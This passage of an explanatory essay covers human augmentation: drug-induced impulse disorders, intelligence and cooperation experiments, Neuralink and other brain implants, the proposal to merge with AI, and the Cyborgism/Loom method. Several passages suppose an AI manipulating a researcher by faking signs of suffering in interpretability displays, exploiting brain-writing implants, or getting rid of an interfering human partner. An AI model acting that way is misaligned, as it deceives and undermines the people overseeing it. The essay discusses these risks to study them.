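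The interviewers selected patients at random during clinic visits, though NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent against 6.9 per cent.

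The disease itself doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 untreated patients with 143 healthy people and found such symptoms about equally common in both. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients and, as MDedge reported, about 45 per cent developed a disorder within five years. This figure is higher than Weintraub's partly because it counts everyone affected at any time, not only those affected when interviewed. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drugs, which is strong evidence that the drugs caused them.

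A 51-year-old probation officer took the agonist ropinirole for restless legs. Gambling and excess spending cost her over £70,000, according to *Probation officer who took Ropinirole for three years fell into uncontrolled spending* (2023), an account by Leigh Day, a law firm that represents claimants. Her doctor did not warn her about the side effect, even when she mentioned her worrying new habits. She eventually made the connection herself and came off the drug.

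Electrodes can also affect self-control. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send pulses to a small region of the brain, often to treat Parkinson's. People usually slow down when choosing between two options of similar value, but Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2007 that patients did not when their stimulators were on, whether or not they were taking their medication. Most studies report that impulse control disorders improve after the surgery, probably because patients then need less medication, but in a minority of patients the stimulation may cause or worsen the disorders.

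This evidence applies mainly to drugs and implants that act on the brain's reward system. It has little bearing on an implant that only reads signals, and less on a language model. The effect is also not inevitable. More than four-fifths of the patients on agonists in Weintraub's study had no disorder, and The Medicine Maker's *Pramipexole's Potential in Depression Therapy* reports only two cases in a trial that gave an agonist to about 75 people with depression.

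However, trials can easily miss a side effect that most people don't experience. If an implant changed the motives of one recipient in ten, a trial with ten volunteers would have a 35 per cent chance of including nobody affected. The trial might also end before the change appeared. In one study of dopamine agonists, half of the disorders that developed took at least 23 months to appear.

The probation officer wanted to stop, so she seems to have kept her considered values even though she lost control of her behaviour. An intervention that left a person's self-control intact but changed what they approve of would be more worrying, because they would have no reason to complain to a doctor and might describe the change as an improvement.

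### Intelligence and cooperation

If cleverer people generally treated others better, that would be some reassurance about augmentation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested part of this idea with 792 participants. They gave British university students a test of reasoning with visual patterns. In one version of the experiment, they split the students into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and had the members of each group play games with one another for money.

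In the main game, two players who cooperated each earned 48 points per round, and two who defected each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but remained at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones.

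The higher-scoring students were no more likely than the lower-scoring ones to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel good. The main difference was that lower-scoring players more often defected just after both sides had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost them far more later. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher-scoring students.

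The payoffs help explain why, because cooperating is riskier when games are shorter. A player who cooperates until a partner defects, and defects from then on, earns more than one who always defects only if enough partners also cooperate in this way. The minimum share is 16 per cent when games last four rounds on average, and 38 per cent when they last two.

These results give Harris some support, because the more able students were better at sticking to a plan that served them well. But the plan was to earn points, and cooperating earned more of them because partners could retaliate. An augmented person who no longer needed other people's cooperation would lose that reason to treat them well. The experiment also compared people who already differed in ability, and raising someone's ability may not have the same effect.

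### Power in the hands of a few

People were less likely to open with cooperation when they knew they were more able than their partners. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 100 people play the same cooperation game, and showed some of them their own test score and their partner's approximate score. This reduced the odds that the more able player would open with cooperation by almost 80 per cent, and the probability by about 12.5 percentage points. The less able players earned about 2.3 points less in opening rounds, while the more able players' earnings stayed about the same.

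In a second game, the players earned something only if they settled on the same outcome, and each preferred a different one. The player who got their preferred outcome received 48 points and the other received 25. Abler players who knew they were abler insisted on their own preference more often. Their partners got their way less often, but the abler players gained nothing, possibly because more rounds ended without agreement. When Lambrecht and colleagues reduced the smaller payoff to 12, the abler players no longer insisted more often. The researchers suspect that the less able players had become less willing to give way. If so, their ability to resist restrained the abler players.

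The differences in ability in these games were modest and the stakes were small. History has larger examples. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 of its own soldiers. The soldiers need not have been crueller than those they fought. An army that expects to lose so few people has much less reason to negotiate. (Psychologists' evidence on whether power itself corrupts people is less reliable. In the best-known study, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the organizers coached the guards in how to behave.)

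Unequal access to augmentation could create a similar gap, as the reader who warned Vinge of "a rather sinister elite" feared. The size of the gap would depend on how fast abilities improved as well as on who started first. Suppose each gain in ability helps produce the next, as Engelbart hoped, and augmented people double their ability every two years. A group with a four-year lead would then be four times as able as the group behind it. If ability doubled every six months, the same lead would make the first group 256 times as able.

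Waiting for prices to fall may therefore not be enough. Mobile phones began as luxuries and spread to most of the world without giving their first owners lasting control over everyone else. Software that anyone can copy could spread the same way. But an implant that few surgeons can fit, or a program that a government keeps for itself, might not spread until its first users had secured their position.

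### Restraints that weaken as ability grows

Most people are safe partly because they can't get away with much. Laws deter a fraudster who expects the police to understand the fraud and prove it in court. A hybrid who could design a scheme too complex for any auditor to understand would have less to fear, and one who could defeat the police would have nothing to fear from them.

Other people also restrain the powerful by refusing to help. A tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom may disobey or talk to a journalist. Software that did their jobs would remove that restraint. Friends and colleagues can challenge a powerful person's self-serving excuses, but only if they can follow the reasoning.

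When a plan takes a long time to carry out, people have time to calm down and others have time to notice what they are planning. Someone who must spend a year recruiting helpers for a coup may decide against it. The faster a hybrid can turn a wish into an action, the less likely it is that others will intervene or that the hybrid will stop out of conscience.

Death limits even those whom nobody can remove from power. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors ordered the release of about a million prisoners. A person who uses a language model will still die, but an upload could last as long as someone maintained its computers.

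Apart from mortality, these restraints depend on how able people are relative to one another. An augmented auditor can investigate an augmented fraudster, and augmented citizens can resist an augmented ruler, so spreading augmentation widely would reduce the danger of tyranny. But it would also increase the number of people who could build a catastrophic weapon, the danger Persson and Savulescu described. Restricting augmentation would have the opposite effects. The conflict is less severe for abilities that help people detect and stop attacks more than carry them out, so those are the safest to spread first.

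## Brain implants and the proposal to merge with AI, from 2016

In 2016, Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (Robbo, 2021) quotes an interview from that year in which Musk said that people already have a digital extension of themselves, but that it has a "bandwidth issue", meaning too little information passes between it and the brain each second. He hoped implants would provide a faster link, which would let people merge with AI. If everyone who wanted the link could have it, he thought, this would also solve the problem of keeping AI under control, "because we are the AI collectively".

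Sam Altman reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 essay called *The Merge*. He expected humans and superhuman AI to come into conflict, as two species do when both want something that only one can have, and he thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He defined a merge loosely enough to include either plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes him saying in the same essay that the merge had already started, with phones, social media and search engines.

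The blogger Tim Urban gave the fullest account of the proposal in a 2017 essay based on conversations with Musk. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) quotes the essay's central passage. When you are hungry, you say "I'm hungry", although the hunger comes from your limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in drives and emotions. In the same way, Musk expected someone with a good enough implant to say "I got it" when their AI solved a problem. If the AI disagreed with them, the argument would feel like thinking something over.

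The proposal claims that people fall behind machines because they exchange information with them too slowly, which researchers can test. It also claims that a closely coupled AI would be part of the person and so would want what the person wants. But an AI could feel like part of you and still pursue something else, just as a craving feels like your own even when you wish you didn't have it. niplav, a pseudonymous blogger who collected the arguments on both sides, also doubts the comparison with the limbic system, because the limbic system is not an agent that has different goals and is more intelligent than the rest of the brain.

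Robbo distinguishes merging with AI from using implants for enhancement, which improves a person's own abilities, for example by adding a sense (researchers have given rats an implant that lets them detect infrared light). Implants could also supply data about how people think and what they value, which developers could use to train AI. Enhancement and merging require a device that reads from the brain and writes to it, but collecting data requires only reading, and perhaps no surgery.

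### What implants can do

Neuralink's first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. The device picks up the activity of nerve cells, and software turns the signals into cursor movements. This is more modest than what Vance describes in *The Merge*, where he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* notes that data travels only from the brain to the computer. Arbaugh sees and hears the computer's output as anyone else would.

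Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026 and more than 30 by November, fewer than it had planned. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* lists 3 implants in 2024 and 16 in 2025, compared with the 11 and 27 that the company had forecast to investors. Musk announced that high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery would begin in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*.

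On 25 November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant. In Urban's essay, Musk hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, and one for people without disabilities in eight to ten.

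Neuralink measures control of a cursor in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the usual test, one square of a grid lights up and the user clicks on it. If the grid has *N* squares, and the user makes *C* correct and *W* wrong clicks in *t* seconds, the rate is

(*C* − *W*) × log₂(*N* − 1) / *t*

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second means roughly one correct click per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's figure of 8 to 10 bits per second for an able-bodied person using a mouse. A participant called Nick exceeded 10 in his first week, and in October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32.

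Matching a mouse is a great improvement for someone who cannot move their hands, but progress has been gradual. In 2017, the best of three participants in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The record has roughly tripled in the nine years since. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would soon beat the record by orders of magnitude. To reach 1,000 bits per second on a grid of 900 squares, a user would have to choose and click about a hundred correct squares every second, and no improvement in the electrodes would make that possible.

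Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out, leaving only about 15 per cent of his electrodes working. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's claims that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious adverse effects. Participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers, each assigned to a letter.

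### Speech, surgery and healthy users

Speech implants have improved faster than cursor control. They read the brain signals a person produces when trying to move the mouth and tongue, and software turns those signals into words. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave one to Casey Harrell, who has ALS and can move almost no part of his body (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). Harrell has used it independently for two years and works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). The researchers published these results in *Nature Medicine*.

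Neuralink's speech study has produced an impressive but preliminary result. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink had not published a peer-reviewed paper or disclosed what the participant was asked to say, and familiar sentences are easier to decode. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink* gives the company's target as 140 words per minute, close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

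Some of this accuracy comes from a language model, which can choose the word that best fits the sentence when the brain signals are ambiguous. A decoder that guesses well produces fluent sentences even when it has read little from the brain. According to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026), OpenAI describes the difficulty as reconstructing what a person intends without inventing it. Roth (2026), in *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding*, tried to avoid relying on a large separate language model and got about 10 per cent of words wrong on a public set of recordings.

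Neuralink's competitors have mostly chosen less invasive designs. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but limits users mainly to simple choices and clicks. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Paradromics, which does put electrodes into brain tissue, has the FDA's permission for a long-term speech study. In *Think Fast*, the company claims a rate of more than 200 bits per second, based on playing sequences of tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity what they had heard. The test shows how much information the device can pick up, but not how fast a user could deliberately send it.

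Altman's company, Merge Labs, wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, and plans to connect with nerve cells through molecules and ultrasound. Infobae describes its method as detecting changes in blood flow, which lag nerve cell activity by a second or more. That delay would be a serious handicap for a fast connection unless the molecules can avoid it. Merge Labs thinks of the work "in decades rather than years". Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, describes Bridge Neurotech, which raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain by ultrasound.

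Meta has decoded typed sentences from brain activity measured outside the skull. Nine volunteers each typed for ten hours while a machine recorded their brains' magnetic fields, and Meta trained a program on about 22,000 of their sentences. The volunteers could already type, so the experiment gave them no new ability.

The implant trials that Neuralink and Paradromics have announced are for people with paralysis or severe loss of speech. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown the device is safe for patients. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* gives 2030 as the target date for implants in healthy people, and reports that Altman said he would not have anything implanted in his own head.

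Writing to the brain is further behind. Neuralink's Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people some sight. In 2024 the FDA gave it a designation that speeds up review, but LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reported in January 2026 that it was still waiting for permission to begin. Even if Blindsight succeeds, it would show only that a device can produce crude images. Musk's third layer of the mind would have to deliver ideas, and nobody knows how to write ideas to the brain.

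### How much a person can say in a second

Investors still repeat the argument about speed. Social Capital writes that the brain receives about a billion bits per second but can express only about ten. It compares this to having fibre-optic internet and replying through a 1990s modem, though a modem of that period sent tens of thousands of bits per second. On this view, an implant would let people express everything that slow typing now holds back.

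The two figures match those of Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, who drew the opposite conclusion in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that require little muscle movement. In blindfold speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so a contestant who memorizes one takes in 65 bits. A leading contestant does this in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits per second, while the fingers are idle.

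If thinking is this slow, a faster connection from the brain to a computer would help healthy people very little. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about ten bits per second, and suggested he could use a telephone instead.

Speech carries about 13 bits per second, at one bit per character. Christophe Coupé and colleagues reported a higher rate for the same speech in 2019, about 39 bits per second in each of the 17 languages they compared. The rate is similar across languages because those with fewer bits per syllable are spoken at more syllables per second. Their figure is higher because they measured how predictable each syllable is from the one before it, and a listener who follows the whole conversation can predict much more. The table converts other rates at one bit per character, assuming five characters per word.

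| Activity | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with imagined fingers (Neuralink's best) | 40 | 3 |
| Speech implant (one Neuralink participant) | 75 | 6 |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 250 | 21 |

Even if Neuralink meets its target, its users will speak no faster than other people. A healthy person who types 40 words per minute can already produce text about four times as fast by dictating. Many people prefer to type anyway, which suggests that they are often not limited by how fast they can output words.

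The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in 2025 that the estimate of ten bits leaves out most of what the nervous system does, such as the constant adjustments that keep a walking person upright. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of the brain. It gives less support to the case for merging with AI, because people don't use those adjustments to give an AI instructions.

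Defenders of implants could also reply that words are a poor medium for some thoughts. An architect may need an hour to describe a house she has pictured, and a device that read the picture would save most of that time. Zheng and Meister suspect that such pictures contain less than they seem to, since people feel they see a whole scene in detail but can report little of what lies outside the centre of their gaze. Similarly, the architect may not have decided where the windows go until somebody asks. Nobody has yet measured how much a person could transmit through an implant that read mental images, so the limit of ten bits per second remains an inference from the tasks that have been measured.

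### One reader and fifty agents

Keeping pace with AI also means taking in what it produces. Suppose one person oversees 50 agents that each write 3,000 words per minute, for a total of 150,000. At a reading speed of 250 words per minute, that person would need ten hours to read what the agents write in one minute.

An implant that doubled the person's reading speed would reduce the ratio to 300, so if the person read passages at random, the chance of seeing any particular one would rise from 1 in 600 to 1 in 300. Doubling the number of agents would cancel this improvement, and that is much easier than doubling anyone's reading speed a second time. niplav makes the same point more generally, arguing that an implant that makes people twice as good at supervising AI loses its advantage when the AI becomes twice as capable.

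The overseer could instead read summaries, or ask software to pick out the passages most likely to contain mistakes. That could help by far more than a factor of two, and it requires no surgery. But an overseer who relies on a summary 600 times shorter than the original has to trust the software that wrote it. A faster implant would not remove that need, since no plausible gain in reading speed would let the person read everything.

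Neuralink's own engineers have shown how little bandwidth it takes to put an AI to work. In October 2026 they spent 72 hours with a participant in the speech study and built a prototype that Tesla Mag describes. The participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. For a man who cannot speak, this is a great help. But the instruction is a short sentence, and the agent might then work for an hour. A healthy user could type the same sentence in a few seconds, so an implant would save almost none of the hour. (By the speed-up formula for human-machine teams, the person's share of this job is already close to zero.)

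### Which part of the hybrid would dominate

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued in 2005 that merging with AI would be pointless even if engineers built an implant as fast as anyone could want. He reasoned that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would hardly matter, making the result almost indistinguishable from a pure AI. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy report this argument in their 2015 survey of responses to AI risk. They attribute a similar view to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers but thought in 2001 that it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

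If a brain and its software start out contributing equally, and the software's power doubles every year while the brain's stays the same, the brain contributes about 3 per cent of the total after five years and 0.1 per cent after ten. A small share of the power does not necessarily mean little control. A driver supplies a tiny fraction of the energy that moves a car but still decides where it goes, because the car has no destination of its own and the driver can see the road. A person joined to an AI that has goals and makes plans too complex for the person to follow would have neither advantage.

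Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the outcome depends on how the brain and the computer are joined. If an artificial extension works on the same principles as the brain and gradually grows together with it, the person might remain recognizably human and keep their original values. Connecting the brain to very different programs that change how it works might instead lead the person to develop "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones.

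The favourable case requires an artificial cortex, which nobody is close to building. Existing connections are to language models and agents, which developers trained separately and which work very differently from brains. Competition could make things worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Bostrom's suggestion that people might hand over one skill after another to modules that feel nothing, until no experience was left. Those who accepted modules that changed their values might outcompete those who refused. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly thought that a human mind could stay competitive with AI only by becoming something very different from a human.

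Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, states a version of the dominance problem mathematically. Machines can add any amount of processing capacity to the hybrid, but Kitamura assumes that a decision counts as the person's own consent only if the crucial processing takes place in the brain. The flow of information between brain and machine also cannot exceed the brain's own processing capacity, Φ, because the brain has to handle its end of the exchange. A person can therefore consent to only a limited amount of processing, however powerful the machine. If AI improves exponentially, it eventually passes that limit, and the hybrid can then keep up only by doing things the person has not consented to.

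This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about consent, and some people would reject that assumption. Patients consent to operations they could not perform or fully understand, because they trust the surgeon. As a remedy, Kitamura proposes enlarging the biological part with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The model has no upper limit on how much the organoids could add, but one of its assumptions is that larger organoids pose a greater risk to a person's identity.

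### Implants as a help to alignment

Even if implants cannot keep people level with AI, they might help people align it. niplav lists several ways. An implant might let researchers look up facts in the middle of a conversation, or hold eleven items in mind at once instead of the usual seven or so. One researcher might send another a complicated idea without explaining it. Better recordings of living brains could also teach neuroscientists more about human values and speed up progress toward uploads.

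niplav also tries to work out what "merging" could mean in practice, since no advocate seems to have explained it. An AI might present possible outcomes to a person with an implant, record how desirable each one seems to them, and pursue those they rate highest. Or a person might follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and object when it begins to go wrong. Engineers could even replace the part of an AI that makes long-term plans, which may be the most dangerous part, with an augmented human, and leave short-term planning to the machine.

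Most of these arrangements would also work with a keyboard. niplav therefore concludes that merging usually just speeds up interaction with an AI, which does not make the AI safe unless something in the interaction already does. Once the AI is more capable than people, the human planner becomes the slowest part of the system, and a company that leaves the human out will have a faster product. An AI whose goals differ from the person's would also have a reason to get rid of a partner who could interfere.

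Implants that make researchers smarter raise the same difficulty as other ways of augmenting them, because the people building dangerous AI could buy them too. niplav suggests that many of those people lack wisdom, which an implant that improves memory may not supply. A company could reserve its best implants for safety researchers, but it would have to give up most of its customers. After collecting all the arguments, niplav considered research on implants perhaps 1.5 times as valuable as before, but still preferred research on how AI models work internally.

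Using implants to collect data avoids some of these objections, because the person doesn't have to keep pace with anything. The limit of ten bits per second applies to what people do deliberately, whereas a device can record brain activity that they never put into words. Robbo, who credits most of these ideas to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, cites his question about how much more useful data a person would produce in 30 minutes with an implant than by typing. At ten bits per second, half an hour of typing produces 18,000 bits, or about seven pages of text. ElonX estimates that Neuralink's wireless link can carry 100,000 times as much, which would be 1.8 billion bits. Most of that would be noise or irrelevant, and nobody knows how much would be useful.

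Developers might use the data to train a model to imitate what was happening in someone's brain as well as the sentences the person wrote, in the hope that it would reach those sentences by more human reasoning. They might also replace a simple yes or no with a richer signal of approval. A commenter on Robbo's post imagined a reaction that scored 4 out of 10 for approval, 7 for funny and 1 for gross, which is more than most people could report at once. To interpret such signals, researchers would first have to match them to feelings that people report, and the relevant structures lie deep in the brain. Robbo also concedes that researchers had hardly used cheaper sources, such as facial expressions and heart rate, because there was still so much to learn from language.

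Learning values from the brain poses a further problem. A compulsive gambler's brain may respond strongly to a bet that the gambler wishes never to make again. An AI trained on that response would learn what tempts the gambler. To learn what the gambler values, it would need to know which desires the gambler endorses after thinking about them, and it may have to ask. Another commenter warned that more data could make some AI designs less safe, since an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want might stop once it could predict them accurately.

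### Giving an AI access to the brain

An untrusted AI usually has to influence people through words and pictures, but a device that writes to the brain would give it a more direct route. niplav argues that people evolved some resistance to persuasion because their ancestors lived among others who tried to manipulate them, but that nerve cells evolved no defense against hostile signals from an electrode. Limiting the device to a few bits or one small region would make it less useful, and would help less than it seems to because the parts of the brain are closely connected. Drugs and electrodes have already changed patients' motives unintentionally, and an AI could look for such effects on purpose.

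MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an attempt to study this danger without experimenting on anyone. The researchers used a language model as a stand-in for a human mind and built a second program, called an AI-Symbiont, to read and alter the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity in a direction that suited the task improved the model's performance, but pushing it the wrong way worsened performance by a larger amount. This may not be true of brains, which differ greatly from language models and can adapt to a stimulus over time. But it is common in complicated systems already tuned to work well, because there are many more ways to disrupt them than to improve them.

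An implant that only reads brain activity is much safer, although an AI could still use it to learn a great deal about the user's psychology. An AI also does not need electrodes to exploit someone who is studying it. niplav imagines a researcher who uses software to display an AI's inner workings. If the AI understood both the software and the researcher, it might alter itself so that the display showed something designed to manipulate the researcher, such as signs that it was suffering in confinement.

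Security engineers would normally deal with such risks by letting the device read but not write, letting the user switch it off, and keeping the AI on a separate computer. Each restriction makes the implant safer but less like a merge. The device that Musk and Urban described, in which a person cannot tell the AI's ideas from their own, would remove the user's best means of noticing an attack. A sensible person would accept such a link only to an AI they already had good reason to trust. Carl Shulman has raised this objection to the whole plan, arguing that creating an aligned AI by linking it to people would require an AI that was already aligned, and the link would then no longer be needed to create one.

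## People who think with language models, and who steers, from 2023

An AI with direct access to someone's brain is still hypothetical, but anyone with a browser can think with a language model. The user and the model are loosely coupled because they exchange only text. Even so, a model that suggests the next sentence of an essay, or a reply to a difficult email, affects choices that a spreadsheet does not. The safety of such a hybrid depends largely on who steers it, meaning who sets its goals and chooses among its options.

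In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and janus (2023) proposed a way to keep the person steering. They wanted researchers to use language models to make faster progress on alignment, before anyone built an AI that could take control from humanity. Janus is the pseudonym of a researcher who had spent about six months working intensively with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, had coined the name "cyborgism".

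### Why they preferred a model that only predicts text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, because in some text, such as exam papers, one question follows another. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

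Kees and janus called a base model a simulator. It can continue a lecture, a quarrel or an instruction manual, but it isn't trained to steer the text toward a particular ending. An autonomous agent, by contrast, chooses actions to achieve a goal.

The base models of the time did not pursue goals, became incoherent over long documents, lacked basic facts about their situation (such as the date), and behaved erratically. Most developers wanted to fix these faults, but Kees and janus thought a dangerous agent would need the abilities these models lacked, so a researcher who added them to get a better assistant would also bring that agent closer. They had the same objection to an AI that only follows orders or answers questions, since it would need nearly all the same abilities. They also expected automated researchers to arrive too late, because an agent able to do important research by itself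 would already be close to a dangerous one.

Their alternative was for a person to supply the missing pieces by holding the goal, remembering the thread and knowing what day it was. The model's erratic behaviour then becomes useful, because someone who needs one very good idea can generate fifty and throw away forty-nine. A company selling a chatbot to the public can't work like this, because even the chatbot's worst answers have to be acceptable.

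### Branching, selecting and editing

Janus had built a program called Loom for this way of working. A session runs roughly as follows:

1. The user writes an opening, such as the first lines of a conversation between two alignment researchers.
2. The model produces several possible continuations.
3. The user picks the most promising one, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for continuations of that, usually within a paragraph.
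4. Loom keeps the other branches in a tree, so the user can return to any earlier point and take a different path.

Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes more than 100. The largest tree of continuations had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. Janus typed very little, often half a sentence or a single word, and still felt able to steer the text almost anywhere.

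This is close to Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence through selection, and a rough calculation shows the amount of amplification. Choosing one of five continuations provides 2.3 bits of information, and choosing one of 100 provides 6.6. At one bit per character, a paragraph of 500 characters contains about 500 bits. Even choosing from 100 continuations therefore provides little more than 1 per cent of the paragraph's information, and the model supplies the rest. Janus noticed a limit of this kind when observing that a person could control any feature of the text, but only so many at once.

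Kees and janus argued that a person who contributes little to a hybrid with a base model can still be "the only one steering". They reasoned that the person's choices push in a consistent direction and add up, whereas the model's contributions have no common purpose.

They also imagined extending the method with models tuned to individual users, prompts that included a user's brain activity, and groups of people who shared their personal models. They called these extensions extremely speculative, and there was little evidence for the basic method either. Janus reported that working with GPT-3 had greatly improved their understanding of language models but had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research.

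### How the plan could fail

The simplest failure Kees and janus considered was that the method might not help enough to matter. It might also speed up dangerous AI directly, because most ways of making a tool more useful also make it more like an agent. In their example, engineers can improve a missile's shape and how they aim it, but they can't predict every gust of wind, so at some point the easiest improvement is a computer that lets the missile correct its own course. Similarly, once someone has made ten thousand selections in Loom, a developer may be tempted to use the record to train a model that makes the next one.

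They worried most that people working to make AI more capable would adopt the same tools. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access and being ready to abandon the project. But they conceded that the better the tools worked, the harder it would probably be to keep them within the alignment community.

Readers of the post also questioned whether the person would be in control. One said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person controls the hybrid they have become part of. Another replied that the unconditional claim about steering was false, because the model also influences the direction of the text when it produces each option.

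Someone who chooses from a set of options has less than full control if somebody else writes the options. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's continuations favour one side of an argument. A user who generates five has only a 23 per cent chance of seeing any that don't, and may never suspect that anything is missing. Generating 100 will almost certainly produce one, but the user may have to read them all to find it.

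Another objection was that a hybrid might develop goals that neither the person nor the model had before. Heavy users also described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. One warned others that they could lose sleep and that the model tended to continue a despairing line of thought. Janus had also felt immersed in this way, but found that seeing several continuations side by side weakened the feeling because each one then looked more arbitrary.

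### When the leading models became agents

The proposal depended on base models, and good ones soon became harder to get. In March 2023 OpenAI restricted code-davinci-002, a base model popular with Loom users, to approved researchers. *the compleat cybornaut*, a guide for newcomers published in May, suggested that companies might release fewer of their best base models in future.

The guide also described a weakness of tuned models called mode collapse, in which a model's answers to the same prompt become very similar, even at settings that should make them vary. Someone who asks such a model for 100 continuations may get the same idea worded 100 ways. The guide suggested using a base model to explore and a tuned one to develop the best branches.

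Since 2024, leading developers have also trained their models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and have sold them as agents that can work for hours. This has supplied many of the pieces that Kees and janus wanted to leave to people. Some developers still publish base models, but most people use models trained to reach goals, and the argument that only the human has a direction no longer applies to those models.

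The argument may never have been fully secure. WillPetillo (2025) points out in *Simulators vs Agents* that the patterns in human text include people's goals and reasoning, so a model can behave like an agent even if the base model has no goals. For example, a base model continuing a story about a blackmailer has to predict what the blackmailer would do next.

People also now steer in less detail. A Loom user made a choice at nearly every paragraph, whereas an agent's user gives it an instruction and checks the result. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people often skipped even that check. The person still sets the goal, but the agent makes many of the choices about how to achieve it, such as which tests to skip or which customers a new rule will inconvenience.

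### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Research on whether people still steer when they think with language models has looked at whether they accept wrong answers, lose skills they no longer practise, or come to want what the software promotes. These problems can occur separately. For example, a driver who follows a satnav into a river has accepted a wrong answer but still wants to reach the hotel. A driver who can no longer read a map has lost a skill but may arrive on time. A driver who comes to prefer routes past restaurants owned by the satnav's maker has adopted the maker's aims.

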